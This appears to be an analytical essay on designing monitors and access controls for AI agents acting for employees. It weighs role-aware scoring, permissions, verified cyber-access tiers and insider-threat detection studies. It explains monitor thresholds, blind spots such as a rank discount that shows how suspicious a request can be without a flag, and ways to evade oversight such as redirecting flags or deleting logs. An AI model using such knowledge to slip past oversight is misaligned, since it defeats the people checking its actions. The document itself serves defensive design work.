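Suppose the monitor's threshold for flagging a request is 7. It gives the upload of customer records a suspicion score of 8, then subtracts two points because the requester is an executive. The score falls to 6, so the monitor doesn't flag the upload. An executive who knows about the deduction knows how suspicious a request can be without being flagged. An outsider who steals the executive's password gets the same deduction.

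The discount can arise without anyone programming it. Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access to powerful models, arguing that this would make them more productive or reduce legal liability. Employees would find it hard to stop them.

Williams is a good test of the claim that rank earns trust, because his employer had many reasons to trust him. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, and from 2016 for one of the firms that became Trenchant. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), a news account of the court filings, he began selling the company's tools to a Russian broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor. He became general manager in October 2024. That month Trenchant learned that some of its software had reached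 a foreign broker, and it opened an internal inquiry in which Williams oversaw the investigator.

The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, apart from a former employee's improper use of the internet. In February 2025 Williams told a developer on a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. The company later fired the developer, who learned from colleagues that it had really suspected him of stealing tools for attacking the Chrome browser. He denied it, saying he worked only on iPhones and had no access to such tools. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that prosecutors accused Williams of standing by while the developer took the blame for Williams's conduct. It is unclear whether Williams set out to frame him.

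In June 2025 Williams signed a contract to sell another tool for $500,000 and delivered it days before an interview with the FBI. He told the agents that the thief had most likely copied the code from the secure network onto a portable device, which was how he had stolen it himself. He had "super user" access, which let him view all activity and logs on that network. He confessed in August, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, a senior official said he had "exploited his senior role". Williams admitted the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

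Williams started stealing two and a half years before he became general manager, so the job can't explain why he started. A monitor that trusted senior staff more would have become more lenient with him while he was still stealing. But an AI monitor of the kind discussed here probably wouldn't have caught him anyway, because he used a portable drive and, as far as the court record shows, no AI agent. The case is better evidence about who should run an investigation than about how a monitor should score an action.

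Robert Hanssen's case is similar in that respect. Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, with breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He worked in counterintelligence, the part of the FBI that looks for spies, and searched the FBI's case database for signs that anyone suspected him. Meanwhile, the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. In 2003, the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that Hanssen went uncaught for so long more because internal security was weak than because he was especially clever.

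Two notorious cases don't show how often trusted people betray their employers, and most people with Hanssen's clearances or Williams's job title presumably never did. But both men had passed the kinds of check that would lead a monitor to treat their requests with less suspicion, and both could follow the search for the culprit in a way a junior thief couldn't have. In both cases, investigators also suspected someone else, who was either innocent or credibly denied the theft. Loss figures leave out this harm from trusting the wrong person.

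### Blindness, a short list, or extra scrutiny

"Treat everyone the same" could describe several different monitors. A fully blind monitor receives no name, title or history and scores only what the agent does. It can't be more lenient toward senior people, but it also can't tell the four customer-records requests apart. Full blindness is also hard to achieve, because people mention their jobs in their requests. The company would have to remove phrases such as "for my board presentation" as well as the signature.

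A less drastic version always flags a short list of acts, whoever asks. The list might include switching off the monitor, deleting its logs, widening one's own permissions, sending a whole customer table outside the company and, at an AI company, removing a model's safeguards. The monitor can use any information, including the person's role, to judge other acts. The reviewer of the flagged migration sees all the context, including the engineer's ticket, and clears it quickly.

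The list has to stay short to limit how many harmless sessions it flags. In the organization with 1,000,000 sessions a month, of which 100 are misuse, suppose that listed acts occur in 20 of the misuse sessions and 200 of the harmless ones. The list then produces 220 flags, about 9% of them real, which take about 18 hours to review at five minutes each. The general-purpose monitor in the earlier example produced over 10,000 flags, of which 0.9% were real. But it caught 90 cases of misuse, while the list catches only 20, so the list can only supplement other monitoring. The list would also flag engineers more often than most staff because exports are part of their job.

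Extra scrutiny of the powerful means flagging executives at a lower threshold or reviewing them more closely. This is role-conditioned monitoring, though people often present it as holding everyone to the same standard. The monitor needs the same information about rank as one that defers to executives, but uses it to apply more scrutiny instead of less. Executives handle mergers, dismissals and legal disputes, so flagging more of their sessions exposes these sensitive matters to more people.

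The argument from fairness fits the short list best, and the argument from harm supports extra scrutiny. The argument about hiding places rules out reduced scrutiny but is compatible with either approach. None of them gives much reason to withhold rank from the monitor entirely, unless the company has found that its monitor defers to a person's rank whenever it has that information.

### Acts that are wrong only for some people

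The main objection to act-only monitoring is that some acts are wrong only because of who does them. A director who buys the company's shares the day before a takeover announcement, knowing about the takeover, has probably committed a crime, while a member of the public who makes the same purchase may just be lucky. Approving an expense claim is routine work for a manager, unless the claim is the manager's own. A monitor could not find the problem in either case by examining only the purchase or the approval, however carefully.

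Forethought's own rules run into this problem. A researcher who trains a model to have a secret loyalty might be preparing a takeover or building a test case for auditors who look for secret loyalties, and the technical steps could be much the same. Forethought suggests, as one solution, allowing such work by default, logging it, and later checking it against the researcher's official duties. Although Forethought's researchers worry more than most about abuse by leaders, they also want reviewers of logs in general to have context about each user's role and duties.

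A defender of equal rules can include facts about the requester in the description of the act. "Approving one's own expense claim" is wrong for the intern and the chief executive alike, as are "trading on inside information" and "exporting records without the owner's approval". This keeps the rule equal, but a monitor that applies it needs data on who submitted the claim, who had the information and who owns the records. With enough of these descriptions, an act-only monitor ends up using many facts about the requester.

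A narrower version of "judge the act alone" is easier to defend. A monitor can consider a person's duties, approvals and conflicts of interest, as long as it treats these facts the same way for everybody, but seniority alone never makes a suspicious act acceptable. The chief executive may well have a right to see merger documents that an analyst may not open, but that right should come from a permission that someone can identify and, if necessary, withdraw. A monitor that follows this rule would flag the chief executive's unexplained export of customer records and allow the analyst's approved mailing.

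### Who receives a flag on the chief executive

A flag is of little use if it goes to the person it concerns or to someone whose job depends on that person. In many companies, the head of security reports to the chief executive, perhaps through one or two others. If the monitor sends its flags to the security team as usual, a flag on the chief executive goes to people with a strong incentive to dismiss it as a false alarm.

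Forethought recommends that AI companies have strong, independent boards, and that AI systems alert independent stakeholders when someone asks for help with a coup. In an ordinary company, the natural recipient of an alert is a director who doesn't work for the chief executive, such as the chair of the audit committee. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires the audit committees of listed companies to set up procedures for complaints about accounting, including anonymous complaints from employees. A monitor's flags could follow the same route. It would make sense to send a copy to a second person, such as the committee's outside lawyer, in case the first recipient is a friend of the chief executive.

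The volume should be manageable. If the chief executive's agent runs 500 harmless sessions a month and the monitor's false-positive rate is 1%, the committee chair can expect about five false flags a month. Speed is a bigger problem, because an upload takes seconds and directors have other jobs. For acts on the short list that can't be undone, the agent could wait for a second authorized person to agree. Everything else could go ahead, and the committee could review it afterward.

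The chief executive must also be unable to delete the logs or change where the flags go. Otherwise, a chief executive intent on serious misuse would start by redirecting the flags. Attempts to redirect them should be on the short list and should also be flagged to the committee.

The same principle applies one level down. Trenchant's parent company, L3Harris, could have run the inquiry or appointed someone with no access to the stolen tools. A workable rule would bar anyone who could reasonably be a suspect from overseeing an investigation. After a leak from a secure network, that includes everyone with super-user access to it. This rule would have excluded Williams without anyone having to accuse him.

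Small firms are a harder case because a founder who owns the whole company may have no independent directors to receive a flag. The founder may also be entitled to do nearly anything with the firm's own money and files, though customers still have an interest in their records, and outside investors or lenders may have one in the accounts. Unless a regulator or a contract with one of these parties requires the monitor to report to someone else, it can report the founder only to the founder.

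## The case for settling roles through permissions and verification

If the chief executive's right to open merger documents should come from a permission that someone can identify and withdraw, a company can settle most questions about role before a monitor reads anything. A login system confirms who is asking, and fixed rules determine what that person's agent can reach. When the analyst asks for the customer table, the database returns "access denied", and nobody has to accuse the analyst of anything or take five minutes to review the request.

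The best argument for this arrangement is that a fixed rule, like the gate in Thornton and colleagues' clinic, takes no account of how a request is worded, so nobody can change the result by being persuasive. Researchers have tested language models on applying access policies themselves, but on this view the models shouldn't be used for that. A fixed rule also gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can read it. If it wrongly lets an executive export something, the company can find the faulty line and correct it, but there may be no such line when a monitor scores the executive's upload 6 instead of 8.

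### Roles, attributes and least privilege

Many companies already use role-based access control. An administrator defines roles, each a bundle of permissions, and assigns people to them. For a person u and a permission p, the rule is

u may use p if there is a role r such that u holds r and r includes p.

When the engineer moves to another team, the administrator removes one role instead of tracking down forty permissions. But if a company creates a role for each job title, permissions will depend on rank again. In its July 2026 guidance on AI agents, Microsoft recommends building roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of around teams or the organization chart. Under this approach, there would be no role for simply being chief executive.

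Attribute-based access control decides from facts about the requester, the data, the action and the circumstances. With ∧ for "and", a rule for the customer table might be

allow export if requester = ticket's assignee ∧ table = ticket's table ∧ destination = ticket's destination ∧ time < ticket's expiry.

This rule leaves out the engineer's job altogether, so it would also allow the analyst's approved mailing.

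Both methods can serve the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every person and program should have only the rights needed for the job at hand, so that a mistake or a theft does limited damage. It is hard to apply to an agent that works for many people, because the agent needs enough rights to serve all of them.

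### The confused deputy

Suppose the company gives its agent a single account that can read the whole customer table. The analyst can't open the table but can ask the agent to, and the database checks only the agent's permissions. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler on a commercial computing service. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics and the company kept its billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved debugging output, and when one user entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

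The obvious fix, letting an agent do only what both it and the requester may do, is sometimes too strict. Hardy's compiler had a good reason to write statistics where users couldn't, and a payroll agent might properly give a manager a team's average salary without showing anyone's individual pay. The agent's designers therefore have to specify whose authority each action uses. According to Microsoft, teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, the user's, or a mix. After an incident, their logs may record which tool ran but not who authorized it.

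Who sees the answer also matters. In the Cloud Security Alliance article *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, Kolhe (2026) retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation. A chief financial officer puts an agent in a Slack channel, where it runs on the officer's login. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent checks that the officer may open the salary files, opens them and posts the answer, so everyone in the channel learns what the chief executive earns.

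Kolhe, who works on AI agents at the identity company Okta, proposes computing what every recipient may see before the agent retrieves anything. Combined with the repair for the confused deputy, and with D(x) for the data that x may see, the agent could use only

D(agent) ∩ D(requester) ∩ D(recipient 1) ∩ … ∩ D(recipient n),

where ∩ means the data common to all the sets. The salary files then never reach the agent, so it can't leak them. The cost is that one temporary worker in a channel of 200 people reduces everybody's answer to what the temporary worker may see. The rule also needs an entry for every recipient. The new supplier isn't in the staff directory, so the company would have to grant it access to the customer records explicitly or the migration would fail.

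### The customer records, from login to upload

With these parts in place, the engineer signs in with a physical security key, and the login system issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that identifies the engineer. The agent has its own identity. When it takes on the task, it gets a token recording that it is acting for the engineer. When the agent sends its query, the database returns only rows that both the agent and the engineer may read.

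For the export, an authorization service checks the ticket against the rule above. The owner of the customer table receives a message listing the table, row count and destination, and approves the export. The service then grants the agent a two-hour export permission. The upload tool can send files only to addresses on an approved list, and it checks the token and the destination again before sending. The log records the agent, the engineer, the approval and the file.

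The database blocks the analyst's request if marketing has no access to individual records. If marketing does have access, the request fails because there is no ticket. The chief executive's request fails for the same reason. A stranger who has only the engineer's password can't get past the security key. One who takes over a session after the engineer has signed in gets further, but the upload tool still sends files only to the supplier's address.

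Microsoft's guidance covers most of these steps. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner, a documented purpose and a fixed set of tools, and requiring extra approval for exports, deletions and changes to permissions. It also says every system the agent calls should recheck the agent's permissions, because a system that relies on an earlier check becomes the weakest point. Microsoft warns against relying on instructions in a prompt, since an agent told only to read can still follow an injected instruction to delete unless its permissions prevent it. The guidance gives no measurements of how much misuse these controls prevent.

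### The same request, two answers

Computer security provides the clearest working case of verified status changing how a model handles a request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to fix them or to exploit them. Anthropic makes the same point about penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses. The difference between the legitimate work and the crime is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Anthropic planned to block such requests on its Claude Fable 5 model until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be legitimate, so the alternative to verification may be refusing everyone.

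OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at different levels of access. The request was for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but still refused to run the exploit against a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, built the live attack and tested it on a local service.

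OpenAI now runs the program under the name Daybreak, with two tiers above standard access. OpenAI's current rules are roughly these:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to | Everyone | Approved individuals and organizations | Approved organizations, with rare exceptions |
| Main uses | Secure coding, code review, threat modelling | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Authorized attacks and controlled vulnerability research |
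| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 models | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

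Blue status allows less on the newest models, so OpenAI evidently treats verification as one input in judging risk. Two people with the same Blue status can also get different answers from Astra, depending on whether their employer has Red approval.

Individuals must be adults on a paid plan and verify their identity. According to OpenAI, they also need a physical security key holding a login credential that cannot be copied to another device. Organizations go through a separate review of their security work and intended uses.

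After approval, a workspace owner still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or groups through their roles. In the Codex app, the user then has to switch it on, because it is off by default. OpenAI previously told companies to limit access by setting up a separate internal workspace. The current design is close to standard role-based access control, with extra rights that users activate when their work requires them.

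In May, OpenAI said it would still block verified defenders from some activities, including credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems. Daybreak users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI also continues to monitor them, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists compromised accounts and use outside the approved scope as risks among trusted users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Verified status is therefore not the only fact about a person that affects the answer.

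### How much verification unlocks

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available with Red access, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor.

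Blue removes the separate filters that screen requests, but Sol itself still refuses nearly everything in this test. Red customers get a different model, trained to refuse less. The jump to 95% therefore reflects both a change of status and a change of model, and the comparison that holds the model fixed shows a difference of half a percentage point. (Most Blue customers do less aggressive work than this, so the test probably understates what Blue does for them.)

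These figures don't show what share of legitimate users the safeguards wrongly block, and other public statements are vaguer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company's automated safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research and says it expects them to affect a small portion of traffic. Anthropic has said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. That figure includes correct blocks and averages over many people who never ask about anything sensitive. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many would be legitimate, so a biologist would have been blocked constantly even if the average across all sessions was low.

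Verification also produces errors. OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals because of a fault in its verification process, then asked them to reapply with no promise of approval. Its support staff can't override a verification decision. Under a fixed rule, nobody can get an exception by arguing for one, even with a good case.

### Anthropic's program, and the employer's position

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access, for work such as malware analysis and incident response, is open to individuals and organizations. Red Team Access covers authorized attacks and is limited to organizations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users to test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass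 destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent.

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations also supply a business registration number. For Red Team Access, an organization must attest to background checks and tighter control of its devices. An in-house red team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Like the migration ticket, this approval covers a particular job and doesn't follow from anyone's title.

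On Enterprise plans, an administrator assigns access by role, and Anthropic advises against giving it to staff who don't do security work. On the cheaper Team plans, every user gets access, so a small security firm's receptionist has it along with the malware analysts.

OpenAI and Anthropic began with different ideas of how selective to be. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's wider program with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued for clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, so that the company wouldn't decide arbitrarily who gets to defend themselves. Anthropic openly weighs factors that require more judgment, including an applicant's legal environment and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.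 But OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field, which an identity check can't establish. Someone still has to judge roles under both programs, but only once, at the application, instead of at every request.

Both companies are vetting customers they may know little about. An employer has already hired its staff and can look up their managers and current assignments. It can also check whether the server under test belongs to the company. Establishing a role should therefore be much easier inside an organization. However, identity checks mainly keep out people who pretend to be defenders, and an employer worries at least as much about staff who are who they claim to be. An employer could therefore learn little about insiders from Daybreak's results, even if they were excellent.

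### Where permissions run out

A permission determines what a person may do, but the same permitted act can serve a good or bad purpose. A customer-support worker must be able to open customer records, so database permissions won't stop the worker from looking up a neighbour for personal reasons. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its Trusted Access program, which governs which models a customer can use but doesn't configure the customer's tools or the scope of a particular job. OpenAI advises developers to check each sensitive tool call against the approved scope, hold ambiguous or risky changes for human review, and block the action if no review is available.

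Purpose limits narrow the gap. The company could let support workers open a customer's record only while that customer has an open case, as the clinic in Thornton and colleagues' test let nurses see only their assigned patients. The worker could still open a fake case for the neighbour, but that takes more nerve than an idle search and leaves a false entry under the worker's name. The limits also stop working once a file leaves the system.

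Permissions also tend to be too broad. Microsoft describes a pattern in which a team gives an agent a general "Reader" role because it is quick to set up. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, the team grants more access than the new task needs and moves on. An agent with modest rights in email, files, tickets and code may also combine them to do something no one approved.

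Old permissions also cause trouble. Kolhe describes a security flaw that let an attacker extract customer data through Salesforce's AI agent. Salesforce's approved list still included a web domain whose registration had expired, and the domain cost $5 to buy. The upload tool in the customer-records example depends on the same kind of list.

The usual remedy is access that expires. If the engineer runs six migrations a year and gets export rights for four hours each time, those rights exist for 24 hours a year. A thief who steals the engineer's login on a random day will probably find no export rights, and would have to request them and risk being noticed. Expiry also removes forgotten permissions, provided the system enforces it. Microsoft notes that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. Requesting access also causes delays, and a company that makes engineers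 wait half a day for a two-hour permission will soon face demands for a permanent exception.

Expiry does little to stop insiders, who can ask for more access when they need it. Williams, the Trenchant executive who sold his employer's hacking tools, had super-user rights on the network he stole from. The best defense against someone like that is to require a second person's approval. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this in 1975, comparing it to a lock that needs two keys held by different people, so that no single theft or betrayal can open it.

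A second approval is useful only if it is set up carefully. The approver should be responsible for the data and shouldn't report to the requester, or the chief executive will get every approval by asking. The approval should cover one table, one destination and a maximum number of rows, and it should lapse if the agent changes any of them. It should also come from a person. If the table owner has an agent clear routine approvals overnight, no second person reviews those requests.

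The owner of the customer table expects a migration this month, so even a careful owner may quickly approve a request from a stranger using the engineer's account, unless the owner phones the engineer. People who approve dozens of requests a day will also start approving them without reading them. That is a reason to reserve second-person approval for acts like those on the short list in the earlier example, about 220 a month across the organization. Someone was going to review those acts anyway, and the review does more good before the upload than after it.

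Once permissions and verification settle roles, a monitor has a narrower job. If the ticket covers records changed this quarter and the agent's query returns ten years of records, the monitor can flag the mismatch without knowing the requester's rank. Misuse by a support worker is harder to catch, because a worker who opens a case, reads the record and closes the case has satisfied every rule. The monitor would need the worker's history to notice that they had done this for eleven customers on one street.

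## Does knowing role and history catch more misuse?

Knowing more about people would help a monitor in cases like the support worker's, but a fact that makes one person look worse can make another look better. A data engineer who steals customer records, for example, looks much like one doing their job. Whether knowing role and history catches more misuse overall depends on how it changes the monitor's estimate of the odds that a request is misuse.

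### Role changes the odds twice

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. For an act by someone in a known role, its odds form is

odds of misuse after the act = odds of misuse in that role × P(act | misuse, role) / P(act | harmless, role).

The odds on the right are the starting odds of misuse, before the monitor has seen the act. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the act is in misuse sessions than in harmless ones. The requester's role affects both the starting odds and the likelihood ratio.

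Suppose data engineers run 50,000 of the organization's 1,000,000 monthly sessions and account for 20 of its 100 misuse sessions. Bulk exports occur in 20% of the engineers' harmless sessions, 0.1% of everyone else's harmless sessions, and 80% of misuse sessions in both groups.

| | Data engineers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of misuse | 1 to 2,499 | 1 to 11,874 |
| Likelihood ratio of a bulk export | 4 | 800 |
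| Odds of misuse after a bulk export | 1 to 625 | 1 to 15 |
| Misuse sessions with a bulk export | 16 | 64 |
| Harmless sessions with a bulk export | 9,996 | 950 |

Engineers start with nearly five times the odds of misuse, but a bulk export is 200 times weaker as evidence against them, so an export by anyone else is far more suspicious. For an act that is equally rare in both groups, such as deleting the monitor's logs, the likelihood ratios would match, and an engineer would be more suspicious because of the higher starting odds.

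Flagging every bulk export catches 80 of the 100 cases, with about 10,950 false alarms. Exempting engineers reduces this to 64 cases and about 950 false alarms, so the share of flags that are real rises from 0.7% to 6.3%. At five minutes a flag, the monthly review falls from about 920 hours to 85. If reviewers instead spent those 85 hours on bulk exports picked at random, they would catch about seven cases. With the exemption, however, this rule no longer catches any misuse by engineers.

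Exempting engineers from review may cost more than it saves. Under the cost rule from the discussion of executive fraud, a $10 review is worthwhile against a $50,000 loss if the chance of misuse exceeds 1 in 5,000. For an engineer's export, the chance is about 1 in 626, well above that threshold. Reviewing all 10,012 exports would cost about $100,000 and could prevent 16 losses totaling $800,000, provided the reviewers recognized each theft in time. On these figures, a company should exempt engineers only if it can't find enough reviewers.

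Checking tickets can recover most of those cases. Suppose 95% of the engineers' harmless exports match an approved ticket, and so do 4 of the 16 thefts. If the monitor flags engineers' exports only when they match no ticket, it catches 12 more cases and raises about 500 more false alarms, for a total of 76 cases and about 1,450 false alarms. This keeps nearly all the benefit of knowing the role, and engineers can no longer export whatever they like without being flagged.

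History adds another likelihood ratio to the formula, which compares how common a person's record is among people who misuse the agent and among people who don't. The monitor can multiply by this ratio only if history adds information beyond what role already shows. Under the rule that flags every export, an engineer who runs 20 harmless sessions a month would get about four flags just for doing the job. If the monitor then treats those flags as suspicious, it counts the engineer's job as evidence of misuse. It should compare the engineer's flags with those of other engineers and take into account which ones a reviewer investigated and cleared.

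### From a baseline to an alert

Security teams were combining role and history long before AI agents existed. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of research on insider threats, describes a threat score that Magklaras and Furnell proposed in 2002. Its inputs included a person's role, knowledge of the file system, access to critical components and record of previous intrusions.

Most such systems begin with a personal baseline, a summary of what one person usually does. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, measure the distance from it as

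deviation = |x − μ| / (σ + ε),

where x is the current amount of activity, μ is the person's moving average, σ is the usual spread around it, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If an engineer averages 10 exports a week with a spread of 3, a week with 22 exports has a deviation of 4, which is very unusual for that engineer.

The next step is to compare the engineer with people in similar jobs. If the rest of the migration team also ran about 20 exports each that week, the explanation is probably the migration. If they ran 9 each, the engineer's exports look more suspicious. Kausar and colleagues' system treats a person's exports as suspicious only if they far exceed those of others in a similar role.

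Kausar and colleagues' system then computes a risk score as a weighted sum of the personal deviation, the peer comparison, signs of phishing or unusual style in email, an estimate of what the person is trying to do, and an anomaly score. The anomaly score comes from an Isolation Forest, trained separately for each role, which measures how easily a record can be separated from the rest. The system issues a confirmed alert when the risk score passes a threshold and at least two kinds of evidence support the alert. A large export would therefore not trigger a confirmed alert by itself, but it might if it followed an unusual login.

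New employees have no baseline. A common remedy is to borrow one from their peers and phase it out:

baseline = (n × own average + k × peer average) / (n + k),

where n is the number of days observed and k sets how long the peer group matters. With k = 20, a new analyst's own behaviour supplies 20% of the baseline after five days and half after twenty. This also helps against someone who starts stealing on the first day, because a purely personal baseline would record the theft as normal.

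When someone changes jobs, their old baseline becomes misleading. Kausar and colleagues use a moving average that gives each new observation a weight of 8% and reduces the weight of older ones to match. If the system updates daily, behavior from the old job still makes up about half the average after eight days and an eighth after 25, so an engineer who moves to marketing may look unusual for several weeks. Giving new observations more weight would shorten this period, but it would also make it easier for a thief to shift the baseline by changing behavior gradually.

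Comparing people with their peers depends on the staff directory, and an outdated entry can cause false alarms or missed cases. Suppose the directory lists 5% of the engineers under other jobs, perhaps because they joined recently. The rule that exempts engineers would then flag about 500 more harmless exports, increasing its false alarms by half. If the directory wrongly lists 1% of everyone else as engineers, the monitor would miss less than one of the 64 cases on average, provided the errors are random. But they may well not be, because people who have left engineering but are still listed as engineers are also likely to have kept their old access, which gives them more opportunity than most to misuse it.

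Peer groups work badly for people with unusual jobs. The chief executive has no real peers inside the company, and the other executives are too few and too varied to provide a stable average. A peer group can also share a bad habit. If everyone in marketing copies customer files to private laptops, the comparison makes the practice look normal.

### Staged thefts in real office traffic

The older field tests added simulated misuse to real activity from a large organization. They are especially useful for measuring false alarms, because the harmless activity came from people doing their jobs.

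In *elicit*, Maloof and Stephens (2007) tried to detect people who stay within their permissions but look at material their work doesn't require. One of their examples is Leandro Aragoncillo, an intelligence analyst whom the FBI arrested after he allegedly searched for and printed classified documents about the Philippines, a subject outside his assignments. Analysts routinely read intelligence, so doing so is little evidence of misuse on its own. *Detecting Malicious Insiders in Military Networks* also recommended considering a user's role to find such violations.

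ELICIT's sensors monitored a corporate network for 284 days, and Maloof and Stephens used the recordings to reconstruct more than 91 million events, such as searches, downloads and print jobs, by over 3,900 people. Only about 15% of the events had a confirmed user, so they inferred the user for many of the others from earlier and later events on the same computer. A monitor for AI agents should have less trouble identifying the user, since the agent normally works for somebody who has logged in. They added each person's job description, seniority, department, projects and office floor from the employee directory. Then 76 detectors looked for odd behaviour, in some cases by comparing people with colleagues in the same job or on the same project, and a Bayesian network combined the results into one threat score.

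To test ELICIT, a separate team acted out five scenarios based on real cases, some of them twice. In one, a system administrator collected financial reports, and in another, an employee about to leave gathered sensitive documents. ELICIT flagged the right person on 16 of the 19 days when someone was acting maliciously, a detection rate of 84%. It also flagged an average of 23 people a day out of 1,548, a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Over two months, or roughly 40 working days, that comes to more than 900 flags for 16 detections.

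The detection rate may be higher than it would be in practice, because the team was told not to mix ordinary work with the thefts while a scenario was running. A real thief would probably do some ordinary work in between, such as answering email. Directory data must have been important for some scenarios, such as the one in which an employee gathered aviation material outside the scope of the job. But the published rates are for the whole system, so we can't tell how many of the 16 days ELICIT would have caught without the directory.

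*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, came closer to comparing role with history. Their 2013 system, PRODIGAL, used records of about 5,500 people at an unnamed company, who each took around 1,000 actions a day. An independent team led by CERT, the security group at Carnegie Mellon University, inserted misuse modelled on real cases into the records. This misuse affected about 0.2% of the people and 0.08% of the user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day).

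PRODIGAL computed over 100 measurements, such as how many files someone copied to removable drives. To decide whether a value was high, it compared a person's day with their other days, with everybody's activity that day, or with their peer group. Ranking each day against the same person's other days gave the best results.

This favours history over role, but role can still help. An engineer's past already includes the exports that the job requires, so a personal baseline captures much of what the job title would add. Role should matter more for new staff, who have little history to compare with. The test also suited personal baselines, because the misuse was added to users' normal activity and would tend to look like a sudden change. A support worker who has looked up neighbours every week for years would show no such change, so a personal baseline could miss the misuse. PRODIGAL still used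 peer groups from the company directory for several scenarios, for example to spot a saboteur opening files that colleagues don't open.

In the best results, the area under the ROC curve reached 0.979, which means that a randomly chosen misuse day would outrank a randomly chosen harmless day about 98% of the time. Among the 50 highest-ranked user-days, misuse was up to 65 times as common as in the data overall. But only 0.08% of all user-days involved misuse, so even at that rate only about 5% of the top 50, or two or three, were real cases. In later experiments on eight months of real activity, described in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues found that the prototype could also detect many kinds of misuse its developers hadn't anticipated. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* extended such tests to 16 months.

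Hospitals have a different problem, because a job title there rules out very little. Thousands of nurses may need to open patient records, but each needs only a few of them. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre therefore looked for a connection between the employee and the patient. If Alice has an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why Dr. Dave opened her record. Their software searched the hospital's database for common explanations of this kind and identified staff who regularly treat the same patients. It could explain over 94% of accesses in data from the University of Michigan Health System.

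That percentage measures how much activity the software could clear, not how much snooping it could catch. A hospital with a million accesses a month would still have up to 60,000 to look into, most of them presumably harmless. The software could also clear a nosy doctor's search for a neighbour who happens to have an appointment. Still, the method resembles the ticket check in the engineer example and, like Thornton and colleagues' clinic test, suggests checking for a specific assignment as well as a job title.

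### Language models as detectors

Language models can read emails, chat messages and logs together, which was difficult for older detectors. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) gave two models 385 synthetic log lines, four of which showed insider misuse. The lines included a username, a command and a count of previous occurrences, but no job title. Both models caught all four threats in each of three runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also flagged about 10% of the harmless lines, and GPT-4o flagged 44.5%.

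Four threats are too few to establish a detection rate, since a detector that catches only 60% of misuse would catch all four about 13% of the time. The false-alarm rates are more informative because they are based on 381 harmless lines. Both models are now old, but the gap between their false-alarm rates is a reason to measure false alarms separately for every model an organization considers.

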